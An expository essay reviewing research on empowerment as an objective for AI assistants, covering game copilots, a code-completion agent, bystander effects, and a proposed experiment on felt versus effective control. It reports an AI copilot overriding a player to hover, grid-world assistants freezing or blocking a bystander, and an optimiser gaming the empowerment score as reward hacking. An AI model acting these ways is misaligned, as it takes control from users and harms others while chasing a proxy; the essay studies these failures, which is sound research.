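During training, both copilots earned a reward for landing in the right place. One also earned a bonus meant to represent the player's empowerment. Calculating channel capacity would have been too slow for a live game, so the researchers simulated ten random flights from the lander's current state and based the bonus on the variance of the final positions.

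Variance measures how spread out the outcomes are, whether or not the player's commands determine them. If we code an open window as 1 and a closed one as 0, random presses give a variance of 0.25 whether the presses or the wind control the window. A reviewer of *AvE* similarly worried that a smart wheelchair might favour jaywalking over a pedestrian crossing because jaywalking has more possible outcomes. The bonus also depended only on the lander's state, so a copilot that overrode every command would receive the same bonus as one that followed them, provided that the lander passed through the same states.

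The bonus can work against landing, since a lander near the ground has fewer places to go. Du and colleagues found that if they made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. They needed the reward for landing to prevent this, so the assistant's design still relied on some assumptions about what players wanted.

Twenty people practised for 25 rounds, then played 50 rounds with each copilot without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the bonus copilot and 17% with the ordinary one. As in an assigned-goal test, the game set a random target, which the copilot couldn't see, so the result is evidence that the bonus helped people steer. But every goal was a landing site, and the study compared only the two copilots, so we can't tell how players would have done alone. The ordinary copilot may also have been a weak baseline, since a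 simulated pilot that gave the wrong command 30% of the time landed in 12% of rounds alone, 9% with the ordinary copilot and 31% with the bonus copilot.

Du and colleagues also asked players how much they agreed with the statement "I had sufficient control over the lander's movement." Agreement averaged 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus copilot and 3.6 with the other. The difference is significant on its own (p = 0.025) but not after correcting for the number of survey questions (p = 0.175). That correction is strict, and the difference is more than a full point, so the bonus may well have increased felt control. However, players also succeeded twice as often with the bonus, and people tend to report more control when they succeed. Players' comments also suggest that the bonus made the lander steadier but gave them less control over the left and right thrusters.

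### Scoring the commands people give

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, did check a score against people's success. They wanted an interface to learn what a user's commands mean, such as hand gestures in front of a webcam, without knowing what the user is trying to do. Their score is

I(command; state and next state) = I(state; command) + I(command; next state | state)

The last term is policy-based empowerment over one step. Reddy and colleagues thought it was not enough, because randomly rearranging the letters on a keyboard doesn't change it. Each key still produces exactly one letter, although few people could type on such a keyboard. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues similarly point out that relabelling can leave mutual information unchanged while the success rate falls to zero. Reddy and colleagues intend the other term to capture how intuitive an interface is, and they assume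 that people give more erratic commands when an interface confuses them. The term is higher when people respond consistently to the same situation.

In 540,000 recorded examples of people typing, controlling simulated robots and playing video games, the rank correlation between the score and success averaged 0.43. In a separate experiment, 12 people moved a cursor with a mouse whose movements the researchers had distorted. The interface learned to raise the score in under 30 minutes, after which people reached their targets faster than with a random interface. This shows that using a score computed from people's own commands can improve how well they steer, although a random interface is a weak baseline.

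The added term has a drawback. Pressing the dead Open button on every sunny day, as in the earlier example, would raise the score.

### A code assistant that stops early

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied empowerment to code completion, in which an assistant suggests code as a programmer types. Long suggestions often start well and then implement the wrong thing. The researchers trained a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to complete only the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

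They tested it with 18 programmers. Each worked on one of two Python problems, simulating either a walk across a grid with lava squares or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. Participants spent up to 25 minutes on the problem without help, then up to 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant was which. The baseline was the same language model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

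| | Trained assistant | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| People who would enjoy using it more | 14 | 4 |
| People who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 | 7 |
| People who thought they deleted less of its work | 17 | 1 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion (characters) | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

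The reported p-value of 0.015 for the main result is one-sided, and the two-sided value is about 0.03. With so few participants, the true share of people who would prefer the trained assistant could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 94%. The difference in relevance was not significant.

The difference in acceptance rates has a much smaller p-value, 0.0002. A test that treats the roughly 9,700 suggestions as independent gives about the same figure. But only 18 people received them, and someone who is reluctant to accept one will probably be reluctant to accept the next, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies.

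People may simply have liked shorter and less frequent suggestions. The trained assistant's suggestions were about half as long as the baseline's, so an untrained model limited to ten tokens would have been a better comparison. Ellis and colleagues tested that model in a simulation, where another language model, Gemma-3-27B-it, played the programmer. It solved 17.6% of 554 problems with the trained assistant and 6.4% with the ten-token baseline, so brevity alone didn't explain the results there. However, the simulated programmer couldn't go back and change its code, so accepting a bad suggestion did much more damage than it would for a person, who can delete it.

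The researchers chose the settings for the human study after a pilot in which people tended to prefer them. This was reasonable, and they chose the baseline in the same way. But these settings included the most important one, how predictable text must be for the assistant to complete it. The main study therefore showed that people liked an assistant tuned to their preferences, not that people like an assistant more as it empowers them more. Showing that would require comparing several settings with different empowerment scores.

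### From channel capacity to one likelihood

Ellis and colleagues never calculated anyone's channel capacity. They replaced it with a quantity that is easier to estimate, then replaced that with another, until they had something they could compute from a single program. If x is the code so far, w is the next token the programmer writes and F is the future text, the last three quantities are related by

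I(w; F | x) ≤ H(w | x) ≈ −log₂ q(w | x)

where q is the probability that a language model gives to the token.

The quantity on the left is policy-based empowerment. It depends on what the programmer tends to write, whereas channel capacity depends on what the programmer could write. Channel capacity would be nearly the same for the two assistants, because the programmer can reject any suggestion and type any program with either. It could differ only if one assistant let people finish more programs in the available time.

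The next substitution replaces mutual information with entropy, which is never smaller. If the next token is predictable, the programmer's choice can't carry much information, so writing it would exercise little influence. But an unpredictable token doesn't necessarily give the programmer much influence. Suppose a programmer is equally likely to give a variable any of four names, and equally likely to sort a list in ascending or descending order. The name has 2 bits of entropy and the sorting order has 1, but only the order affects what the program does. An assistant that stops where entropy is high may therefore leave the programmer to make trivial choices. The earlier theorem linking policy-based empowerment to reward doesn't solve this problem, because empowerment can be low even when its upper limit is high.

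If F includes the token that the programmer has just typed, the name does affect the future text by appearing in it, and the entropy and the mutual information are equal. Programmers usually care more about what the program does, but the score then counts typing a character as influence over that character, which is why the unplugged keyboard in the earlier example scored high.

The final substitution estimates the entropy from one token. If a programmer writes one token 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the entropy is 0.47 bits. But even a perfect language model would give an estimate of 0.15 bits from the common token and 3.32 bits from the rare one. These estimates average to the correct value over many programs, but are wrong for any single program.

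The language model's predictions may also differ from the programmer's. Ellis and colleagues didn't show it the problem the code was meant to solve, so its predictions could be uncertain at a step that would be obvious to anyone who had read it. They also trained the assistant on solutions written by another language model rather than by people, so it learned what is predictable in that model's code.

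Some evidence suggests that a model's uncertainty coincides with choices people want to keep. In *From Guessing to Placeholding* (2026), people marked the parts of a piece of code that an assistant should leave blank. Language models had much higher entropy in those parts than in the parts people thought an assistant should complete. This supports using a model's uncertainty to decide when to stop, but it doesn't show how much each choice affects the finished program.

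In training, the assistant learned to produce the longest continuation for which the sum of −log₂ q stayed below a threshold. The threshold was 0.32 in the simulation, so each continuation had a probability of at least 80%. The threshold was 4 in the human study, which allows continuations with a probability as low as 6%. Small uncertainties can also add up to the threshold without any real decision. If each token has a probability of 80%, the sum passes 4 at the thirteenth token, whatever that token is.

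A summary of the 2026 version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* suggests that people like an assistant that does the easy work and leaves them the interesting part. They may, but the threshold in the human study was loose enough to include code that was far from certain.

### Are accepted suggestions a sign of control?

The questionnaire covered relevance, deletions and enjoyment, and left space for notes, but had no question about how much control the programmers felt. Ellis and colleagues also don't report how many participants solved their problem with each assistant, which would have been a rough measure of effective control.

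The editor arguably recorded indirect signs of control. People delete code because it isn't what they wanted, so someone who deletes less is presumably getting closer to the program they have in mind. Accepting a suggestion is likewise some evidence that it fit what the programmer was trying to do. These measures also don't rely on people's memory.

The deletions favour the trained assistant less than they seem to, though. People deleted fewer characters from its suggestions because those suggestions were shorter. If accepted suggestions were about as long as the others, people deleted roughly 22% of each one from the trained assistant and 16% from the baseline. People may also leave a mistake in place because they haven't noticed it.

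Acceptance has a similar problem as a measure of control. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) cites earlier research in which acceptance rates correlated strongly with how productive programmers felt. But someone who accepts everything an assistant writes may finish quickly and have little say in the result. Enjoyment is no better a measure, since Claude users rated conversations that could disempower them more favorably than average. The study's results suggest that the trained assistant was less annoying, but they are weak evidence that it gave programmers more control.

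### Asking about control directly

Asking users about control isn't difficult, and other researchers have done it in studies of assistants that weren't trained on empowerment. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), people who played *Lunar Lander* with copilots rated how in control they felt and, separately, how much their inputs had affected the lander's path. *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (2025) compares two assistants for a spreadsheet and a design program. One did the whole task, and the other guided people through it and let them automate the steps they chose. Of 20 participants, 18 felt more in control with the assistant that guided them in the spreadsheet, and 16 did in the design program.

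In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) described four versions of the same household robot to 21 people aged 18 to 34. Participants answered six questions about each version, adapted from the Sense of Agency Scale, on control, intention, predictability, free will, decisions and responsibility. The table gives the ratings predicted by the researchers' statistical model, on a scale from 1 to 5.

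| Robot | Who decides how it acts | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled by the user | The user, at every moment | 3.4 |
| Taught by the user, then acts alone | The user, in advance | 2.5 |
| Fully autonomous | The manufacturer's program | 1.5 |
| Remote-controlled by a hired professional | The professional | 1.4 |

People expected to feel less agency when the robot acted on its own, but whether someone else was in charge of it mattered more. Participants rated the robot taught by its user one point above the fully autonomous one, though both act alone. Those who trusted the hired professional rated that professional's robot about 1.25 points higher, which would put it level with the robot taught by its user.

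An empowerment score might not follow this pattern. If a request to the robot counts as an action, a reliable professional who waters whichever plant the user names gives the user as much influence over the plants as a remote control does. Trust would change the score only if it reflected how reliably the professional carries out requests. This resembles the earlier dispute about servants and volunteers, where it mattered whether a person's success depended on someone else's goodwill.

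The participants also didn't always want the robot that gave them the most agency. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they preferred robots that act alone, and many ranked the remote-controlled one last. For fetching medication or making a snack for a child with allergies, they overwhelmingly wanted to control the robot themselves. Which assistant people prefer may therefore depend more on the stakes of the task than on how much control the assistant leaves them. For example, people might willingly give up control in a short programming exercise with no consequences but insist on keeping it at work.

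Participants rated imagined robots, based only on a video and written descriptions. They might feel differently after a week of steering a real one around a kitchen by remote control.

### What happens to everyone else

An assistant can raise its user's empowerment by lowering someone else's. A coding assistant, for example, might suggest a change to shared software that helps its user but breaks a colleague's work. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated this problem on a grid of 25 squares. A user and a bystander, both simple programs, walk to changing destinations while an assistant moves boxes that can block their way. The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to help the user reach an inferred goal. They count the bystander as disempowered if its empowerment is lower than it would be with an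 assistant that acts at random.

| What the assistant can do | Layouts with disempowerment, maximising empowerment | Layouts with disempowerment, inferring goals |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The 96% figure comes from assistants that inferred the user's goal. The researchers suggest that these assistants froze the bystander because its movements got in the user's way. Assistants that maximised empowerment had less reason to freeze it, because they treated its movements as random and already allowed for them in their calculations.

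The other percentages are hard to interpret. By the paper's definition, any decrease counts as disempowerment, so an assistant with no systematic effect on bystanders could appear to disempower them in about half of the layouts by chance. A random assistant is also a strange standard, because in some layouts the bystander starts out trapped in a corner and random moves will sometimes free it. An assistant that leaves the box alone then counts as disempowering the bystander, even though the bystander is no worse off than with no assistant.

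The individual cases are more convincing. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's destination, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the destination for the rest of the round. It had no information about where the bystander wanted to go, and its objective gave it no reason to move.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 106 layouts where the ordinary version had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Someone has to decide whether that trade-off is fair, and adding the scores assumes that a bit of empowerment counts equally whoever has it. Heitzig and Potham instead propose an objective that accounts for how power is distributed among people and over time.

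The simulated bystanders have no feelings, and the score measures only where they can move in the next three steps. Still, the case of the blocked destination shows why studying only the person using an assistant isn't enough. Participants in both the landing game and the programming study worked alone, so the results could not have shown a loss of control for anyone else.

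## What experiment could reveal a gap between the score and effective control?

To reveal a gap between the empowerment score and effective control, an experiment would have to measure both, along with felt control, in the same people and situations. The landing-game study came close by measuring success and felt control, but it did not report an empowerment score for each player. Psychologists have long faced a similar problem in testing intelligence and anxiety, which nobody can observe directly, so their methods are a good place to start.

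### Checking a measure without a perfect criterion

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked how to validate a test when no criterion is fully adequate. They argued that a concept like anxiety gets its meaning from a network of predictions about what people can observe. Researchers support a test of anxiety by confirming many different predictions from that network.

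Their example of success is the thermometer. People first noticed that some objects feel hotter than others, and the height of a column of mercury roughly matched those feelings. People eventually trusted the thermometer over touch because it was more consistent. It gave nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material, and its readings were almost linearly related to the pressure of a gas.

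The thermometer replaced felt warmth as the measure of temperature because its readings predicted things other than feelings. To replace felt control in the same way, empowerment would need a similar record, above all in predicting which goals people can reach.

Cronbach and Meehl list three possible reasons for a failed prediction: the test doesn't measure the concept, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was flawed. Researchers may then revise the test or the theory, but they have to check the revision on new data. For example, the one-second horizon that suited the car-steering game would need to be tested in a new experiment.

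### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Two measures of the same thing should agree even if they use different methods (convergent validity), and a measure should not agree too closely with measures of other things (discriminant validity). *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposes checking both at once by measuring several traits with several methods and tabulating all the correlations.

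In one of their examples, a 1934 study, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The high correlation mostly reflected the method, since children who liked a classmate probably rated them well on everything. In another, three tests of "social intelligence" correlated with each other at 0.23 to 0.31, but at 0.29 to 0.40 with different kinds of tests of general mental ability. The tests therefore gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate trait.

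Measuring empowerment, felt control and effective control in two ways each would give six measures and 15 correlations between them. The table shows roughly what to expect if empowerment measures effective control, and felt control is related to both but distinct.

| | Empowerment: true rules | Empowerment: player's learned model | Felt control: rating | Felt control: payment | Effective control: gain from choosing |
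|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment: player's learned model | High | | | | |
| Felt control: rating | Moderate | Moderate | | | |
| Felt control: payment | Moderate | Moderate | High | | |
| Effective control: gain from choosing | High | High | Moderate | Moderate | |
| Effective control: success after a hidden change of goal | High | High | Moderate | Moderate | High |

This design departs from Campbell and Fiske's matrix, which applies every method to every trait, because a questionnaire can't measure channel capacity. The learned-model score, the rating and the payment also share a source of error because they all depend on what players believe. Overconfident players would have high values on all three. Marsh describes an extended version of the method that uses latent correlations, which are estimates with measurement error removed. That would help with random error but not with overconfidence,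 which isn't random.

### A game with four corners

The experiment below is a proposal. Nobody has run it, although most of its parts have precedents.

A token starts in the middle of a board with four corners. On each turn, the player picks a colour for the token and presses one of four keys, each marked with a meaningless symbol and assigned to a different corner. The token always takes the chosen colour, but the key determines the corner only some of the time. Otherwise the computer sends the token to a random corner, which may be the one assigned to the key.

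The researcher varies three things independently, which gives eight versions of the game:

- The computer obeys either 80% or 40% of key presses.
- In versions with help, the computer sends the token to the player's goal whenever it disobeys, instead of to a random corner.
- Players have either one colour or 16 to choose from, and the colour never matters for the goal.

*Virtual Co-Embodiment* (2019) provides a precedent for varying how much a person's commands count. Two people shared control of one virtual body, with shares that added up to 100%. Each person's share accounted for 66% to 83% of the variation in ratings of control, depending on the task.

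*SoftNash* (2025) compares eight levels of computer guidance for manual movements. Ratings on the Sense of Agency Scale averaged 2.1 out of 7 with the firmest guidance and 6.4 with none, but workload was lowest with moderate guidance. Recording several measures is therefore worthwhile, because they may not change together.

To calculate the score in the proposed game, the researcher counts the key and the colour as the action, and the token's final corner and colour as the observation. The horizon is one turn. If the computer obeys 80% of presses, the token reaches the chosen corner 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. The uncertainty that remains is

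H = 0.85 log₂(1/0.85) + 3 × 0.05 log₂(1/0.05) = 0.85 bits

Four corners allow at most 2 bits, and the score is 1.15 bits. The 16 colours add 4 bits. The table shows the scores and the share of goals that a player who knows all the keys would reach.

| Presses obeyed | Help | Score with 1 colour (bits) | Score with 16 colours (bits) | Goals reached | Goals reached by random presses | Goals reached after a hidden change |
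|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | No | 1.15 | 5.15 | 85% | 25% | 85% |
| 80% | Yes | 1.15 | 5.15 | 100% | 40% | 80% |
| 40% | No | 0.29 | 4.29 | 55% | 25% | 55% |
| 40% | Yes | 0.29 | 4.29 | 100% | 70% | 40% |

Help raises the success rate to 100%, but much of that success would happen whichever key the player pressed. The gain from choosing is the player's success rate minus the rate random presses would achieve. With or without help, this gain is 60 percentage points if the computer obeys 80% of presses and 30 points if it obeys 40%.

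The last column covers rounds where the player's goal changes before they press a key, but the helping program still aims for the old goal. Help then makes things worse, because the token reaches the new goal only if the computer follows the player's key press.

The help doesn't affect the score because the researcher calculates it before anyone has a goal, when the computer is equally likely to aim for any corner. Once the goal is known, the computer's interference is more predictable, and the score in the bottom row would be 0.64 bits instead of 0.29. Either calculation is defensible, but the earlier one suits an assistant that must compare situations without knowing what its user will want.

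Arithmetic guarantees one gap. A version with 16 colours in which 40% of presses work scores nearly four times as high as a version with one colour in which 80% work, although players reach fewer goals in the 16-colour version. As with the lamps and the door, this depends on the goals. If more than about 24% of the goals required a particular one of the 16 colours, people would reach more goals without help in the higher-scoring version.

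A researcher could therefore rig the result by choosing the goals. To avoid this, the researcher could have a separate group play freely and say what they were trying to do, then draw goals in proportion to how often the group mentioned them. The table assumes that nobody in this group cared about colour.

We can't calculate how real players will behave. They may never learn the keys, the colours may distract them, or they may mistake help for control.

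### Explore first, get a goal later

Each player starts with 40 turns of free play. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also put exploration first in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, a study with 517 people and 43 small grid worlds. Participants explored a world without reward for as long as they liked. They knew what type of task would follow, but learned the specific target, such as an arrangement of objects to produce, only after they finished exploring. Withholding the target prevents people from learning only the part of the world they need to reach it.

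People can cope with goals that arrive late. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, showed 80 children and 120 adults three machines that made stars. One made stars that matched the size of the slot, one always made the same size, and one made random sizes. Only the first gives its user any empowerment over the size. Yiu and colleagues then added an extra-small slot to every machine and asked for an extra-small star, which no participant had seen. Among adults, 81% chose the first machine's new slot, as did 46% of children. Guessing between the machines would give 33%. Only 5% of adults used the random machine, even though its outcomes were as varied as the first machine's.

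After the free play, the player distributes 20 counters among the corners to show where they expect each key to send the token. The researcher calculates a second empowerment score from these answers. *Stress-sensitive inference of task controllability* (Ligneul, Mainen and colleagues, 2022) used predictions in a similar way. Participants pressed coloured buttons while shapes appeared. Under some rules the next shape depended on the button, and under others it depended only on the previous shape, so the shapes were no less predictable when participants lacked control.

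Ligneul and colleagues occasionally asked participants which shape would follow one button and which would follow another. Someone who predicts different shapes believes that the choice of button matters. In the first experiment, the 50 participants predicted different shapes about 76% of the time under one controllable rule and 82% under the other. Their answers fitted a model that compares how well one can predict the next shape with and without knowing which button was pressed. The difference between the two, averaged over many presses, is one-step policy-based empowerment.

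The experiment could show that the learned-model score is sometimes higher for a player who is confidently wrong than for one who is unsure but reaches more goals. Suppose a player thinks the computer always obeys, knows two of the keys, and can't tell which of the other two leads to which corner. This player can expect three distinguishable outcomes, so their score is 1.58 bits. Another player is equally sure of all four keys but has two of them swapped. The second player's score is 2 bits, although they would reach only 45% of goals in the unhelped 80% version, compared with 65% for the first player.

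Players then complete a series of rounds, each with a randomly drawn goal. In a third of the rounds, the goal changes but the helping program is not updated. Players know that the computer sometimes fails to carry out their commands, but not that it sometimes helps them.

### Ratings and bets

After each version, players rate from 1 to 7 how much their choice of key affected where the token went. The researcher also offers a final round with a $1 prize and asks players the most they would give up from it to press the key themselves instead of having the computer press one at random. The computer then draws a price. If the price is no higher than the player's limit, the player pays it and presses the key. Otherwise, the computer presses. Under this rule, players do best by stating what the choice is worth to them.

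For someone who knows the keys, that is 60 cents if the computer obeys 80% of presses and 30 cents if it obeys 40%. Help doesn't change these amounts, so a player who offers more for the same choice with help has probably mistaken help for control. People may also pay a little because pressing keys is more fun than watching, so comparing offers between versions is more informative than looking at the size of each offer. Spiering and colleagues similarly paid people for accurate estimates of their control.

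Asking people to judge time intervals would be less useful as a second measure of felt control, because the estimates Didion and colleagues collected didn't reflect whether people had a choice.

People feel more in control when things go well, so success is still a confound. *Sense of control buffers against stress* describes experiments that varied control by making a task harder, then adjusted statistically for difficulty and reward. It also mentions yoking, in which a person without control receives the same outcomes as a person with it.

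The four-corner game allows a more direct comparison. In one version, the game obeys 40% of presses, and the computer sends the token to the goal two-thirds of the times it disobeys. A player who knows the keys will succeed 85% of the time, as in the unhelped version that obeys 80%, and will miss in the same directions equally often. But the gain from choosing is only half as large. If players rate the two versions equally, they are judging control by results. Players can tell the versions apart only by what they learned in free play or by pressing a wrong key.

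### What the results could mean

| Result | About the score | About the feeling | About the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| More obedience raises the score, ratings, payments and gain | It passes an easy test | It responds to real differences in control | Players learned the keys well enough for a fair test |
| More colours raise only the score | It counts options that players don't need | It isn't swayed by useless options | It is sound if the list of goals is fair |
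| More colours raise the score and ratings but not the gain | It follows felt control better than effective control | It depends partly on the number of options | It may omit something players value |
| More colours reduce the gain | It moves in the wrong direction | Ratings show whether players noticed the loss | It picks up the cost of distraction |
| Help raises ratings and payments but not the gain | It is right not to change | People mistake success for control, even when money is at stake | Raw success would have been misleading |
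| Help raises ratings but not payments | It is right not to change | Ratings mix success with control, while payments don't | Raw success would have been misleading |
| The learned-model score predicts which players gain most | The true rules alone are not enough | Confident players may still be wrong | It includes skill, as effective control should |

The second row would be the clearest evidence of a gap, but a defender of the score could answer that the researcher should have left colour out of the observation. That change is reasonable, but it requires knowing which outcomes matter, and the revised score needs its own test.

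The two measures of effective control could also give conflicting results. Help doesn't change the gain from choosing, but it lowers success after a hidden change of goal, by 15 points if the computer carries out 40% of presses. Success might fall further for a real player who relies on the help and stops paying attention. Researchers would then have to decide whether control includes being able to change one's mind.

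### How many players?

Within any one version, the score from the true rules is the same for everybody, while the learned-model score differs between players. The experiment can therefore test whether players with higher learned-model scores gain more from choosing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation r at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed is about

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / z]² + 3, where z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

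For r = 0.3, z is 0.31 and n is 85, which matches the figure in Cohen's *A Power Primer* (1992). A correlation of 0.5 would need 28 people, and one of 0.1 would need 783.

The study needs at least 85 people. Cohen recommends a stricter 1% level for studies that test several hypotheses, which raises the minimum to 125. If unreliable measures shrink a true correlation of 0.3 to about 0.22, the study needs roughly 150 people even at the 5% level. Estimating a correlation precisely also takes more people than detecting one. With 85 people and an observed correlation of 0.3, the true value could plausibly be between 0.09 and 0.48.

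These must be different people. If 85 players each try all eight versions, the researcher has 680 sets of answers but still only 85 people, much as the roughly 9,700 code suggestions went to only 18 programmers.

The correlation between the true-rules score and the gain across the eight versions means very little, because it depends on which versions the researcher chose. For players who know all the keys, the correlation is 0.21. It would be 0.39 if the larger palette had four colours instead of 16, although the players would steer just as well. Estimating how closely empowerment tracks control in general requires a sample of situations that weren't chosen to make a point.

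### Letting an optimiser choose the game

An assistant that maximises empowerment also selects the situations with the highest scores, which risks reward hacking. People usually adopt a proxy, a measure that stands in for what they really want, because the two go together under ordinary behaviour. In normal traffic, for example, a higher average speed means shorter journeys. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a worse true result than under ordinary behaviour. They found it in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in the training of language models from human feedback.

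The same thing can happen in the four-corner game. Suppose the ordinary versions obey 40, 60 or 80% of presses and have one or two colours. Across these six versions, the score and the gain from choosing correlate at 0.57, and the average gain is 45 points. An optimiser then builds a new version with nine upgrades, each of which either makes the computer obey another 10% of presses, starting from 0%, or doubles the number of colours. Doubling the colours always adds one bit, while no increase in obedience adds more than about half a bit, so the optimiser uses all nine upgrades on colours. The resulting version has 512 colours and a score of 9 bits, but its keys do nothing.

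This example is deliberately extreme. A proper second stage would use a generator that also varies the number of corners and keys, and whether the keys have labels. One group would play random versions, a second would play the highest-scoring version of every ten generated, and a third would play the highest-scoring of every thousand. Guckelsberger and colleagues have already had people play levels generated to meet empowerment targets, but those targets were chosen averages, not the maximum.

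The main comparison should be the average gain in each group. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups takes 64 people in each, according to Cohen's tables. If the gain is lower in the optimised versions than in the random ones, maximising the score reduces control, however strong the correlation was beforehand. If the gain rises from random to best-of-ten but falls at best-of-a-thousand, the score is safe to optimise only mildly.

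Comparing the correlations themselves requires more participants and is harder to interpret. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.46 in one group from 0.20 in another takes 177 people per group. The optimised versions will also have similar scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens a correlation even when the underlying relationship hasn't changed. The researcher should therefore also check whether the relationship found in the random versions correctly predicts the gains in the optimised ones.

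Suppose the first optimiser exploits the colours, and the researcher removes them from the observation. The next optimiser might add more corners with unlabelled keys, which raise the score calculated from the true rules but take people too long to learn. Each repair needs a new search and new players. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest instead penalising the optimiser for straying from ordinary behaviour. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on their work, explains that this keeps the system close to familiar behaviour when the proxy is only weakly correlated with the true goal. A fourth group could play versions made by an optimiser with this penalty, to test how much of the improvement in control the penalty preserves.

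### Outside the game

Part of the method would work with a real assistant. Halfway through a task, a researcher could ask a programmer to build something different, without telling the assistant, and measure how much longer the programmer takes than when working without an assistant. The researcher could also ask how much the programmer would pay to make the remaining decisions themselves. Neither test requires an empowerment score, so the results of both could be used to check one.

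The score itself is harder to obtain. In the game, the researcher wrote the rules and can calculate empowerment exactly. Nobody has a table of probabilities for a person's job or marriage, so any score would be an estimate, and a gap between it and effective control might come from the estimate instead of the formula. People's own models are unreliable too. Ligneul and colleagues found that people who had received electric shocks they couldn't escape later underestimated their control in the button task. Their learned-model scores would presumably have fallen even though the task was the same.

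The game also lasts only one turn. Some of the control people care about most takes years to use, as when a qualification makes a different career possible. A researcher can lengthen the game to dozens of turns, but not to a decade. A score that works over dozens of turns may fail over longer periods, for the reasons the example of the locked room with a typewriter illustrates.

Most important outcomes also depend on other people. In Spiering and colleagues' experiment, participants learned to predict the joint result better than they learned how much of it they controlled. Someone on a successful team may likewise have little idea how much their own decisions matter. Their bets would be a poor guide to their effective control, and a researcher couldn't easily measure that control by having them make random choices at work.

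Goals are the hardest part to reproduce. The hidden change tests whether people can still pursue a new goal that a researcher gives them. Outside the laboratory, people develop new goals themselves, and an assistant they use every day may influence which ones occur to them. A researcher could record a person's goals before they start using the assistant and test a year later whether the person can still reach those goals. But people also abandon goals for good reasons, and failing to reach one of those is not a loss of control.
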